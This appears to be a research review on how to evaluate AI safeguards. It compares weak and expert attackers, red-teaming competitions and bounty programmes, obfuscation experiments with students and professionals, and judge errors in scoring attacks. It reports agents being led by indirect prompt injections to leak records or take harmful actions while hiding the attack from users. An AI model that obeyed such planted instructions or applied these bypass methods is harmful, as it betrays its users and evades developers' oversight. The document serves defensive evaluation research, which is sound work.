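Weak testers can also make a safeguard look harmful. In the same study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents on AgentDojo tasks. The organisers ran each task on the same model with and without a safeguard and didn't tell competitors which was which. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, which covered five safeguards, a larger share of the submitted attacks succeeded against the protected version. On one model, the share rose from 9% without PromptGuard to 24% with it.

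PromptGuard almost certainly didn't make the model easier to attack. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful attack, so competitors who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. A few people doing this could raise the success rate for one task well above that for another. The researchers add that some competitors may have sent the same attack repeatedly. MELON was the exception, lowering the rate on five of six models.

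Counting whether anybody succeeded doesn't rank the safeguards either, because they all get the same score. The researchers compared the competition with the search in 29 combinations of task, model and safeguard. At least one competitor succeeded in each combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, so the competitors' 100% success rate came from combining many people's efforts.

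### Attacks adapted to one safeguard

A weak tester may not know which safeguard is in place. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Models can read the text in the picture but are less likely to obey instructions they find there. A program first developed attacks against unprotected models, and the researchers ran the same attacks on protected models to represent an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The program then developed new attacks directly against the protected models.

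| Protected model | Fixed attacks | Transferred attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4% | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16% | 14% | 30% |

Adapting the attacks raised the success rate against Kimi and GPT-5.4 mini about elevenfold, yet the four models rank in the same order under transferred and adapted attacks, including the tie in the middle. Adapted attacks aren't always stronger, so testers who want to find the worst case need to try both kinds. When Zhang and colleagues used a different attack program, transferred attacks succeeded on 21% of tasks against the protected GPT-5.4 mini and adapted ones on only 4%. The program had a limited budget and seems to have searched in the wrong place.

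The researchers also hired seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company, for a total of 144 hours and about $20,000. The experts could attack with or without the defence and could see how the model responded. The defence lowered their success rate on all four models they attacked. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 98% to 7%, and on GPT-5.4 mini from 48% to 21%.

When unprotected, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked much stronger than GPT-5.4 mini against the automated attackers and much weaker against the experts. This is the clearest change in ranking in any of these studies, though Zhang and colleagues don't comment on it.

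| Attacker, with no added defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed attacks | 2% | 29% |
| Attack program that learns | 6% | 28% |
| Seven human experts | 98% | 48% |

The three rows use different tasks. The fixed attacks covered four kinds of work, the learning program covered banking and general office work, and the experts covered only banking. This probably doesn't explain the reversal, because most of the learning program's tasks were also banking tasks. The experts' row also counts a task as breached if any of their 386 successful strategies worked on it, so they had far more tries than the other attackers. They may also have spent more of their time on Haiku. The reversal could therefore come from how many attempts the experts made, and on which model, as much as from their skill. Either way, a developer who had chosen between the two models using automated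 tests would have picked the one that the experts broke on 41 of 42 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their picture defence and three others against the same three attacks. Theirs did best, with attacks succeeding 4% of the time on each of three models. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove planted instructions, came second, at 32% on GPT-5.4 mini and 18% on Kimi. Nobody adapted the attacks to each defence, so the ranking might change against a stronger attacker. On GPT-5.4 mini, the picture defence stays ahead of DataFilter even against the strongest attacks found so far. All the automated attacks combined, including the adapted ones, succeeded against it on 18% of the same tasks, which is still below the 32% that three unadapted attacks achieved against DataFilter. Better attacks could only raise DataFilter's figure. On Kimi, the ranking is uncertain because one set of transferred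 attacks reached 50% against the picture defence, and nobody has measured what an equally determined attacker would achieve against DataFilter.

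## Do students and professionals agree in software security experiments?

In most of the AI studies so far, the weak attackers were programs. Software security researchers have run experiments with human attackers, mostly students, since at least 2007. The protection they have studied most is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Companies use it to delay people who want to remove copy protection or cheat in a game.

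### Fifteen students against VarMerge

Viticchié and colleagues tested VarMerge, a protection that packs several of a program's variables into one so that a reader can no longer tell which value is which. Their participants were 14 Master's students and one doctoral student in Turin, where no course taught reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). Each student attacked two small lottery programs, one protected and one unprotected, with about 105 minutes for each. They had to find the winning numbers in Lotto and make Lottery draw only numbers from 1 to 20. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and which program was protected, so practice could not favour either version. They dropped one student whose recorded times looked like a mistake.

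| Program and version | Students who succeeded | Average minutes, including failures | Successes per hour, successful students only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto, clear | 6 of 6 | 6.5 | 10.75 |
| Lotto, VarMerge | 5 of 7 | 56 | 1.61 |
| Lottery, clear | 3 of 7 | 30 | 3.98 |
| Lottery, VarMerge | 1 of 7 | 95 | 0.65 |

VarMerge cut the rate of successful attacks to about a sixth on both programs. Fewer students succeeded when it was applied (6 of 14, compared with 9 of 13 without it), but a difference that small could be due to chance.

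The close match between the two programs is weak evidence because the figure for the protected Lottery comes from a single student. The rate also leaves out everyone who failed. If failures count as zero successes per hour, VarMerge cut the rate about 9-fold on Lotto and 18-fold on Lottery. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but VarMerge lowers the rate under both calculations.

### Reasons to expect the same from professionals

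Viticchié and colleagues pointed out that they only compared the two versions, and gave three more specific reasons for using students. They chose programs easy enough for a fair number of students to succeed in the time available. They did not expect the best students to be much worse than hackers at solving problems. They also argued that a group of students with similar expertise gives as valid a comparison as a group of hackers with similar expertise.

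Choosing easy programs avoided a tie at zero, but it only makes the effect on students measurable.

The argument from similar expertise is weaker. If all the testers are about equally skilled, differences between them are less likely to distort the comparison of clear and protected code, so the result is more reliable for people like them. It doesn't show that the protection would slow a more skilled group as much.

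The students' behaviour suggests that the effect would be smaller for professionals. Students facing VarMerge used the debugger more and spent most of their time running the program instead of reading it. According to Viticchié and colleagues, protections like this are meant to stop attackers who read the code, and are weaker against attackers who watch it run. Professionals have more practice at analysing running code, so they would probably lose less time. They would still have some extra work, which is a better reason to expect an effect in the same direction than any resemblance between students and hackers.

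### How rarely anyone checks

De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, examined 571 papers on obfuscation and ways to defeat it. Only 20 (3.5%) reported experiments in which people protected or attacked software. Professional security experts took part in just three experiments, and only five papers described experiments lasting a working day or longer. Most participants attacked small programs with one or two protections, whereas companies usually combine several. De Sutter and colleagues call it an open question whether such results extend to real attacks.

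Researchers have practical reasons for using students. *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025) points out that professional hackers are rare, expensive and often unwilling to let anyone watch them work. Its experiment used 152 Master's students, 89% of whom had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering. The students received the program's source code and had to find and fix a planted bug. Real attackers usually have only the finished program and must first reconstruct something readable from it. Regano and colleagues left this stage out so that they could measure only how well obfuscation hinders understanding. But professionals' tools and experience help at this stage, so leaving it out hides some of the difference between professionals and students.

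Even when researchers compare two protections, they tend to test them on students. Regano (2020), in *Empirical assessment of the effort needed to attack programs*, studied a protection that moves parts of a program to a server the attacker can't inspect. The most effective version reduced the attackers' success rate from 89% to 52%, and moving many small pieces worked better than moving a few large ones. Unlike the VarMerge result, this result ranks two protections, so a company could use it to choose a product.

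### How professionals attack

*How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) reports a rare study of professionals, made possible by a European research project. Security companies had their testers attack three heavily protected products: a media player, a licence manager and a system for one-time passwords. The products ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of code, compared with 238 for the clear version of Lotto. The testers then wrote reports, and seven researchers labelled 459 passages in them.

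The professionals regarded removing a protection as difficult and laborious. They preferred to leave it in place and interfere with the running program until it did what they wanted. If that failed, they might write their own code to get around the protection. They kept estimating how much work each approach would take and often dropped those that would take a lot of work, even if they were likely to succeed. They also adapted their tools or built new ones. Limits on file size and network access on the device also slowed them down, though these were not protections.

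So professionals work in ways that can bypass what slows students down. A test in which people must understand obfuscated code measures a step that a professional may be able to skip. Suppose one protection makes code very hard to read but is easy to bypass, while another leaves code easier to read but is hard to bypass. Students who read the code would rank the first higher, but professionals might rank the second higher.

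That is a hypothesis, since the reports contain no timings and nobody attacked unprotected versions for comparison. The difference is partly one of degree, because the students attacking VarMerge had also begun to run the program instead of reading it.

An experiment by many of the same researchers shows how hard it is to guess the professionals' ranking. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) had 74 students attack a racing game and a chat program to test two protections. One replaced the meaningful names in the code with random ones, and the other, which was more complex, added false branches that never run. The simpler renaming did more to stop students completing their attacks.

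Professionals might well agree with students that renaming protects a program better than false branches do. Renaming permanently removes the original names, while analysis tools can help identify false branches, as one of the professionals' reports describes. Greater skill would therefore help an attacker more against false branches, and renaming would remain the stronger protection. But professionals can also find the important part of a program by watching how it communicates with the rest of the computer, which makes the names matter less. We can't tell which of these advantages is larger without an experiment.

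### When obfuscation helped the reader

Obfuscated code may not always be harder to understand. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of short functions without running the code or looking anything up. The table gives the share of their 600 answers that were correct.

| Version of the code | JavaScript | Python |
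|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 38% |
| Uninformative names | 21% | 53% |
| Misleading names | 26% | 50% |
| Altered control flow (the order of steps is disguised) | 26% | 43% |
| Uninformative names and altered control flow | 16% | 48% |

Every kind of obfuscation made the JavaScript code harder to understand, but students did better on every obfuscated version of the Python code than on the original. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names in the Python code led students to guess wrong, and that students traced the steps more carefully without those names.

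The improvement in Python could be chance, since each percentage is based on about 60 answers. The difference between the languages is harder to attribute to chance, because uninformative names lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points in JavaScript and raised it by 15 in Python. However, the JavaScript and Python code was obfuscated with different programs, and the functions also differed.

Experience changed the size of the effect, but not in a consistent direction. Students with more JavaScript experience did better on the original code, but obfuscation narrowed the gap between the groups and often reversed it. Because the experienced students' performance fell more, a test with beginners would have made obfuscation look less effective than a test with experienced readers. In Python, experience helped most against misleading names, so a test with beginners would have made that protection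 look more effective. Evaluators therefore can't safely correct results from weak testers by relying on the usual assumption that such testers make a safeguard look more effective than it is.

These comparisons are rough because only 11 students had a year or more of JavaScript experience, only 15 had that much Python, and all of them were undergraduates. Students who knew Python did better on Python, with 51% to 52% correct compared with 32% for those who had never used it, but did no better on JavaScript, so a single measure of "programming experience" would not have shown this difference.

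### Students and freelancers storing passwords

Researchers have also compared how well students and professionals write secure software. Websites should store passwords in scrambled form, so that a thief who copies the database can't read them. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a day to write the login system for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. In each half, some students used a framework with ready-made functions for secure storage, and the others had to write their own.

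Without an instruction about security, none of the students stored the passwords securely. Ready-made functions did not help those who did not think to use them. In a follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina and colleagues reported that only 2 of the 20 students without the instruction attempted secure storage, compared with 14 of the 20 with it.

When the researchers asked about the omission, students often said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. The team tested this by hiring freelance developers online for a similar task. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues explain that the team set up a front company so the freelancers would think it was an ordinary job. The freelancers also didn't store passwords securely without prompting, and they shared the students' misconceptions and outdated methods. The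 effect of the instruction therefore held for both groups.

This is good evidence that students can show the direction of a large effect. It is less useful for judging what happens when testers and attackers differ greatly in skill, because the students and freelancers had similarly little knowledge of password storage. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an experiment with users of the code-sharing site GitHub, in which neither professional status nor a security background was related to how secure people's solutions were.

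A more direct lesson for red-teaming from the password studies is that instructions can matter more than who receives them. Students told to store passwords securely were seven times as likely to attempt it as students from the same university who weren't told. Redwood's contractors may have been another example, since their instructions narrowed the attacks they tried.

### A design that only experts could use

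One of the experiments in Feitelson's review did find a reversal. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*, hired 99 professional consultants for a day and recruited 59 students to make a series of changes to a program that controls a coffee machine. The researchers had written a centralised version of the program, in which one component made most of the decisions, and a delegated version, in which many components each made a few. Experts in software design recommended the delegated style.

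The researchers divided participants into five levels, from undergraduates to senior consultants, and randomly assigned people at each level to one of the two versions. Each group had between 27 and 36 people. Everyone first made the same practice change, so the researchers could allow for differences in skill.

Undergraduates and junior consultants struggled with the delegated design and did far better with the centralised one, while senior consultants needed less time with the delegated design. Arisholm, in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, attributes this to how people read code. Novices trace the program step by step and experts don't need to, and tracing is harder when the decisions are spread over many components. The centralised design was better on average, so a researcher with even a large mixed sample would have recommended the design that was worse for the most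 skilled people.

The ranking reversed between groups here, but junior consultants had the same trouble as undergraduates, so the split was not between students and professionals. An organiser who replaces students with junior contractors may pay much more and get the same ranking.

However, the participants were maintaining a program rather than attacking one. The reversal also came from a design that experts had developed for people who think like them. Developers don't build safeguards to suit expert attackers, so there is less reason to expect such a strong reversal. A safeguard could still produce one if it blocked a beginner's step-by-step approach but left an expert's shortcut open.

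### What carries over to AI safeguards

The evidence from software supports using non-experts to test whether a safeguard has any effect. VarMerge and the password instruction both had large effects compared with doing nothing, and it's hard to see how greater skill would have reversed either one. There is less evidence to support using non-experts to choose between two safeguards that both work. The experiments on renaming and on moving code to a server used students for that kind of comparison, and the nearest experiment with a wide range of skill, on the coffee machine, found a reversal.

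Professional attackers probably also go around AI safeguards, as they do software protections. Developers often ask contractors to get harmful answers out of one chatbot through its ordinary interface, but a professional who only wants the answer can look for another product built on the same model or switch to a different model. A test that doesn't allow this will rank safeguards by how well they resist a direct attack, which may not be how they fail.

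The speed figures are much harder to apply to AI safeguards. Someone attacking ordinary software has a copy of the whole program and can experiment in private for as long as they like. De Sutter and colleagues assume that such an attacker will always succeed eventually, so protection is meant to make the attack more effort than it is worth. Someone attacking a hosted AI system usually sees only its replies, and the developer can detect the attempts, ban the account or patch the weakness. The same request may also fail once and succeed the next time. A sixfold reduction in successes per hour against a fixed program is therefore weak evidence of how long a safeguard will last when both attacker and developer can respond. The software results apply more directly to open-weight models, because attackers can download the whole model and experiment on it unobserved.

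Students may also be closer to experts in skill when the attack is a conversation with a chatbot than they are in the software experiments. Reverse engineering takes years to learn well, and most of Regano and colleagues' students had barely started, whereas talking to a chatbot takes far less training. When an attack requires building a search program for a specific safeguard, the comparison with professional hackers who write their own tools is probably the better guide.

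## Can open competitions and bounty programmes rank safeguards?

Anyone may enter an open competition, and the prizes attract a few very skilled people along with many beginners. A bounty programme pays for each successful attack reported and often screens applicants. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes competitions as a unique way to assess the security of AI systems. Whether they can also rank those systems depends partly on which result the organisers count.

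### Average success and best success

Suppose entrant i makes K_i attempts against a safeguard, and each attempt succeeds with probability p_i. The expected average success rate is

Σ K_i p_i / Σ K_i,

where Σ adds up over all entrants. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − Π (1 − p_i)^K_i,

where Π multiplies over all entrants. The average depends mainly on whoever makes the most attempts. The chance of any success depends much more on the most skilled entrants, because one person with a high p_i can bring it close to 100%.

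Average success rate and the best attacker's result can rank safeguards in opposite orders. In a hypothetical competition, 100 entrants each try ten harmful goals once. Against safeguard X, one expert finds a method that reaches all ten goals and nobody else reaches any, so the average success rate is 1%. Against safeguard Y, 40 entrants reach the same three easy goals and nobody reaches the other seven, so the average is 12%. X ranks higher by average success rate, but Y ranks higher by best result because no entrant reached more than three goals against it. The average is the better guide if real attackers work alone, but the best result matters more if one of them is likely to publish a method.

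The best entrant's success also depends on how many people enter, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can break a given safeguard.

### A competition in which every model failed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models. They tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded.

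Entrants broke every model in every scenario, so best success could not rank the models. Zou and colleagues compared them by average attack success rate, and the Claude models had the lowest. The researchers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, but most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. An evaluator who allowed ten attempts would therefore have missed most of the differences between models that appeared with one.

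The average success rate depends partly on how entrants chose to attack. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect attacks, planted in data the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Suppose two models both have these success rates. If entrants use indirect attacks in 20% of their attempts on one model and 50% on the other, the models will score 10% and 16% despite being equally strong.

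A model's starting date can also affect its results. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, when entrants had already practised on the other models and could reuse attacks that had worked. Zou and colleagues warn that the late start may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3.

### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition devoted to indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, entrants had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of the attack in its final message to the user. The organisers asked developers to switch off separate filters, so the results rank models, not the full products that people use.

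Average success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The researchers also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to measuring the best attacker. Opus 4.5 again did best, with entrants breaking it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini in all 37 and DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 that it could run, so this measure can't rank those two against each other.

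### Do equal numbers of attackers make the comparison fair?

The 50 most active entrants account for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each on average, compared with about 80 for each of the others. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In four of these groups, a single person had supplied every attack. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

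The researchers acknowledge this unevenness but argue that the success rates still reflect differences between the models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

The lack of a correlation is very weak evidence that the number of attackers has no effect. If that number varies only between 130 and 160, an effect would be hard to detect among 13 models.

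The similar numbers of attackers are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that the models faced equally skilled attackers. Suppose that, against two equally strong models, skilled entrants succeed in 8% of their attempts and everyone else in 1%. If skilled entrants make 80% of the attempts on one model and 40% on the other, the success rates will be 6.6% and 3.8%, even if exactly 150 people attack each model. The comparison depends on how the 50 busiest people divided their time, which a count of attackers doesn't show.

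The same arithmetic limits how large a difference uneven skill can produce. In the example, two equally strong models could differ by at most a factor of eight, however entrants divided their effort. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5. For skill alone to produce that gap, skilled entrants would have to be at least 17 times as successful as the rest and concentrate almost entirely on Gemini. This is very unlikely, especially since each entrant saw the models under random names. Success rates against the three Claude models ranged only from 0.5% to 1.3%, and uneven skill could explain differences that small.

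Skill may also have varied less than the concentration suggests. The top 50 entrants account for about the same share of successes as of attempts, so they seem to have dominated largely by making more attempts. If frequent and occasional entrants succeed at similar rates, it matters less which of them attacked which model.

The models also stayed in largely the same order throughout the competition, so a lucky streak is unlikely to explain the ranking. A group of skilled people could still have favoured the same model from start to finish.

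Model settings are another possible cause. The organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for all models except Gemini, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. In a later test, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

### The same attacks on every model

Dziemian and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on every model so that the comparison wouldn't depend on who attacked which model. They used 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Opus 4.5 remained the strongest, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini, the weakest model in the competition, was no longer last. 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

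The limit of nine may explain Gemini's improvement. In the competition, someone who found an attack that worked on Gemini could add many more successes by making small changes to it. In the rerun, those variants carried much less weight. The rerun has a different bias, because it includes only attacks that had already worked on some model. Of those 2,679 attacks, 344 had originally broken Gemini and only 44 had broken Opus 4.5. The researchers also ran each attack on the model it had originally broken, which should have made Gemini look worse.

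The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. These rates are high, because an attack often fails when repeated on the model it first broke. But none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earlier competition.

This asymmetry is better evidence for the ranking than the number of attackers. If most methods that beat the stronger model also beat the weaker one, a more skilled attacker is unlikely to reverse their order. But the asymmetry supports the order only for models that are far apart in robustness, and only against the methods these entrants found.

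### Easy and hard tasks sort different people

The difficulty of a defence determines which attackers can be distinguished by their results against it, as a ten-day event in September 2025 shows. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests, set 11 tasks for the event, most of which involved extracting protected data from an AI system. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. Of those 217, 213 (98%) solved the introductory task and 74 (34%) solved the last.

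The 98% partly reflects how Bozdemir and colleagues defined active players. They counted only people who had solved at least one task, which excludes anyone who tried the first task, failed and left. Only 42% of those who registered solved the first task.

The last task distinguished among the strongest players. The published figures imply that 123 players solved all ten of the other tasks, and that 72 of them (59%) also solved the last. Only two of the remaining 94 players solved it.

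The first task could separate complete beginners from everyone else, but it would barely distinguish among active players. The last task would barely distinguish among the 94 weaker players, because nearly all of them would score zero.

Open events attract both expert and non-expert testers, which is an advantage only if the organiser reports results separately by skill instead of combining them into one average.

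The weaker players' results still showed which task was hardest. Two of the 94 solved it, while ten solved the second-hardest. But the tasks had different goals as well as different defences, so the gap may not be due to the defences alone.

### Choosing targets and giving up

People in an open event decide what to attack and when to stop. In the HackerOne event, 47 of the 217 active players never tried the last task, and all 47 had solved fewer than ten tasks. Of the 170 who tried it, 44% succeeded, or 34% of all active players. A hard defence can therefore look easier to break than it is when weak attackers skip it.

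This can reverse a ranking by average success rate. Suppose 100 novices and 10 experts attack two safeguards, and experts succeed in 10% of attempts against either. Novices never succeed against the harder one but succeed in 2% of attempts against the easier one. If everyone makes 20 attempts on each, the average success rate is 0.9% against the harder safeguard and 2.7% against the easier one. But if novices see no progress against the harder safeguard and give up after five attempts each, the average success rate against it rises to 2.9%. It then looks slightly weaker than the easier one, although neither group succeeds in a larger share of attempts against it.

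Something similar may have happened on a small scale in Gray Swan's later competition, where entrants made 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini. If beginners were more likely to avoid Opus, the true gap between the models is wider than the gap in their success rates.

Prize rules influence which models people attack. Gray Swan's earlier competition paid for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Paying for the total encourages people to target the easiest models, where they can repeat a successful attack, and this further raises the attack success rates on those models. Paying for being first encourages skilled people to concentrate on models that nobody has broken. The models therefore face different attackers as well as different numbers of attempts. Redwood avoided this by assigning its contractors to classifiers at random.

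### Copied attacks and repaired defences

Entrants also learn from one another, so their successes are not independent evidence. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied copying in 563,349 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding their own account, then tried to talk the models guarding other accounts into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account.

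Players reused attacks that had broken their own defences. Within a week, they used 10.0% of these attacks against someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking often. Attacks that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attempts but 23.2% of successes.

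Copying attacks can change a ranking because a popular attack may work better on one target than another. In Gray Swan's earlier competition, one attack template broke three Gemini models in 45% to 58% of scenarios but broke Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in only 33%. Zou and colleagues nevertheless list Llama among the models most vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. If most entrants had copied that template, Llama would have looked stronger than it was.

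Copying also makes results look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give the average success rate for one type of agent as 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are close to independent. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed word still counts as a new attempt.

Defenders learn from attacks as well. Chen and colleagues found that, among players who returned within a week of an attack breaking their defence, 32% had changed the defence within an hour of the breach and 78% within the week. They grouped attacks with nearly the same wording into families and, in 218 cases, could compare how often the family that caused the breach succeeded before and after the change.

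| Target of the attack family | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The player who changed defences | 54% | 24% |
| Other players | 30% | 28% |

After the repair, the breached players went from much weaker than the others to slightly stronger against that family of attacks, so a ranking made beforehand would have been out of date. In a more closely matched comparison of 203 cases, they improved by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. The improvement probably doesn't just reflect earlier bad luck, because attacks from the same family kept succeeding 55% of the time when players did not change their defences.

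The repair worked less well against variants of the original attack, though. Relative to other players, attack success fell by 47.4 points for the exact text that had caused the breach, but by only 16.5 points for a looser family that included more distant variants. An evaluator who retested the repaired defence with the original attack would therefore overrate it. The game used 2023 models, and its players chose when to make changes, so the effects may differ in size for current systems.

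A competition that lets developers patch their safeguards while it runs has the same problem, because the total score combines several versions of each safeguard. A developer who repairs a weakness on the second day is still marked down for failures on the first. Freezing every safeguard until the end gives a clearer ranking but doesn't measure how quickly each developer responds.

### Screened attackers and successive versions

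Anthropic screened the people who tested its first Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company invited 405 of the 800 people who applied. Applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company chose the applicants with the highest scores. Most of those invited had some experience, and a sizeable minority said they hunted for bounties full time.

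This screening probably made the invited group more skilled, but written answers measure skill less directly than a trial attack does. Many of those invited did little or nothing. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 each.

Participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues reported the best results instead of an average. No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nine reports answered more than six.

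By contrast, a week-long public challenge in February 2025 ended with four teams earning rewards, one of them for passing all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The challenge had 339 participants. Anthropic's Jan Leike estimated that entrants had spent about 3,700 hours by the time someone first passed every level (quoted in The Decoder, 2025).

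These results are a poor basis for ranking the two systems. The questions and prizes differed, and the prototype in the first programme was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The outcome of the public challenge also depended on a few people, and the system might have finished unbroken if those four teams had not taken part.

Anthropic's later programmes compare successive systems. Cunningham and colleagues ranked their four systems by vulnerability rate, which allows for differences in effort, but the rates are based on small counts.

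| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

If the old filters and the single classifier were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the single classifier's favour about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 50% for the production version versus the cascade, and about 15% even for the old filters versus the production version. These calculations assume that people found the vulnerabilities independently. If one skilled person found several, the evidence is weaker still. The last column gives a similar order, but its zero for the cascade covers only the bounty programme, and experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks.

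The rules also changed halfway through. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 in an earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and raised the top reward to $35,000 for the cascade and the production version. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the grading criteria. It also stopped charging queries against a fixed credit and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions.

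Some of these changes would make the later systems look weaker, since better-paid and better-prepared attackers should find more vulnerabilities. Others would make them look stronger. For example, people can waste queries freely when they don't have to pay for them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries. We can't tell from the counts which effect was larger. Comparing the old filters with the single classifier, or the cascade with the production version, is therefore fairer than comparing systems from before and after the change, but the counts are too small to settle either of these fairer comparisons.

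## Can the scoring of attacks produce a false ranking?

A test that uses the right attackers can still rank the safeguards wrongly if its counts are small, as Anthropic's were. Mistakes by the judge can also produce a false ranking, however large the counts are.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different systems

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes change a success rate. If the judge scores one response per goal, then on average

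measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for safeguards X and Y, the gap between their measured attack success rates is (TPR − FPR) × (α_X − α_Y), where α is the true success rate. The judge's mistakes shrink the gap but keep the order, as long as the judge is more likely to flag a real success than a failure.

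If a judge's true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR) differs between systems, the judge can create a gap between equally strong systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the outputs from each correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. Equal accuracy on two systems therefore doesn't show that a judge has the same TPR and FPR on both.

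False alarms distort the ranking more when the attackers are weak. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes against both safeguards, but wrongly flags 5% of failures against X and 2% of failures against Y as successes.

| Attackers | X, true rate | X, measured | Y, true rate | Y, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 5.9% | 3% | 4.6% |
| Strong | 20% | 22% | 60% | 55% |

Safeguard X is three times as strong as safeguard Y against both expert and non-expert attackers, but the non-experts' results rank Y higher. Non-experts fail so often that most of their recorded successes against X are failed attacks wrongly scored as successes.

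Repeated attempts make false breaches more likely if one flagged response is enough to count a goal as reached. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent, it would record a false breach for 18% of goals after 20 failed attempts and 63% after 100. A safeguard can therefore look weaker than another because testers made more attempts against it, even if none succeeded.

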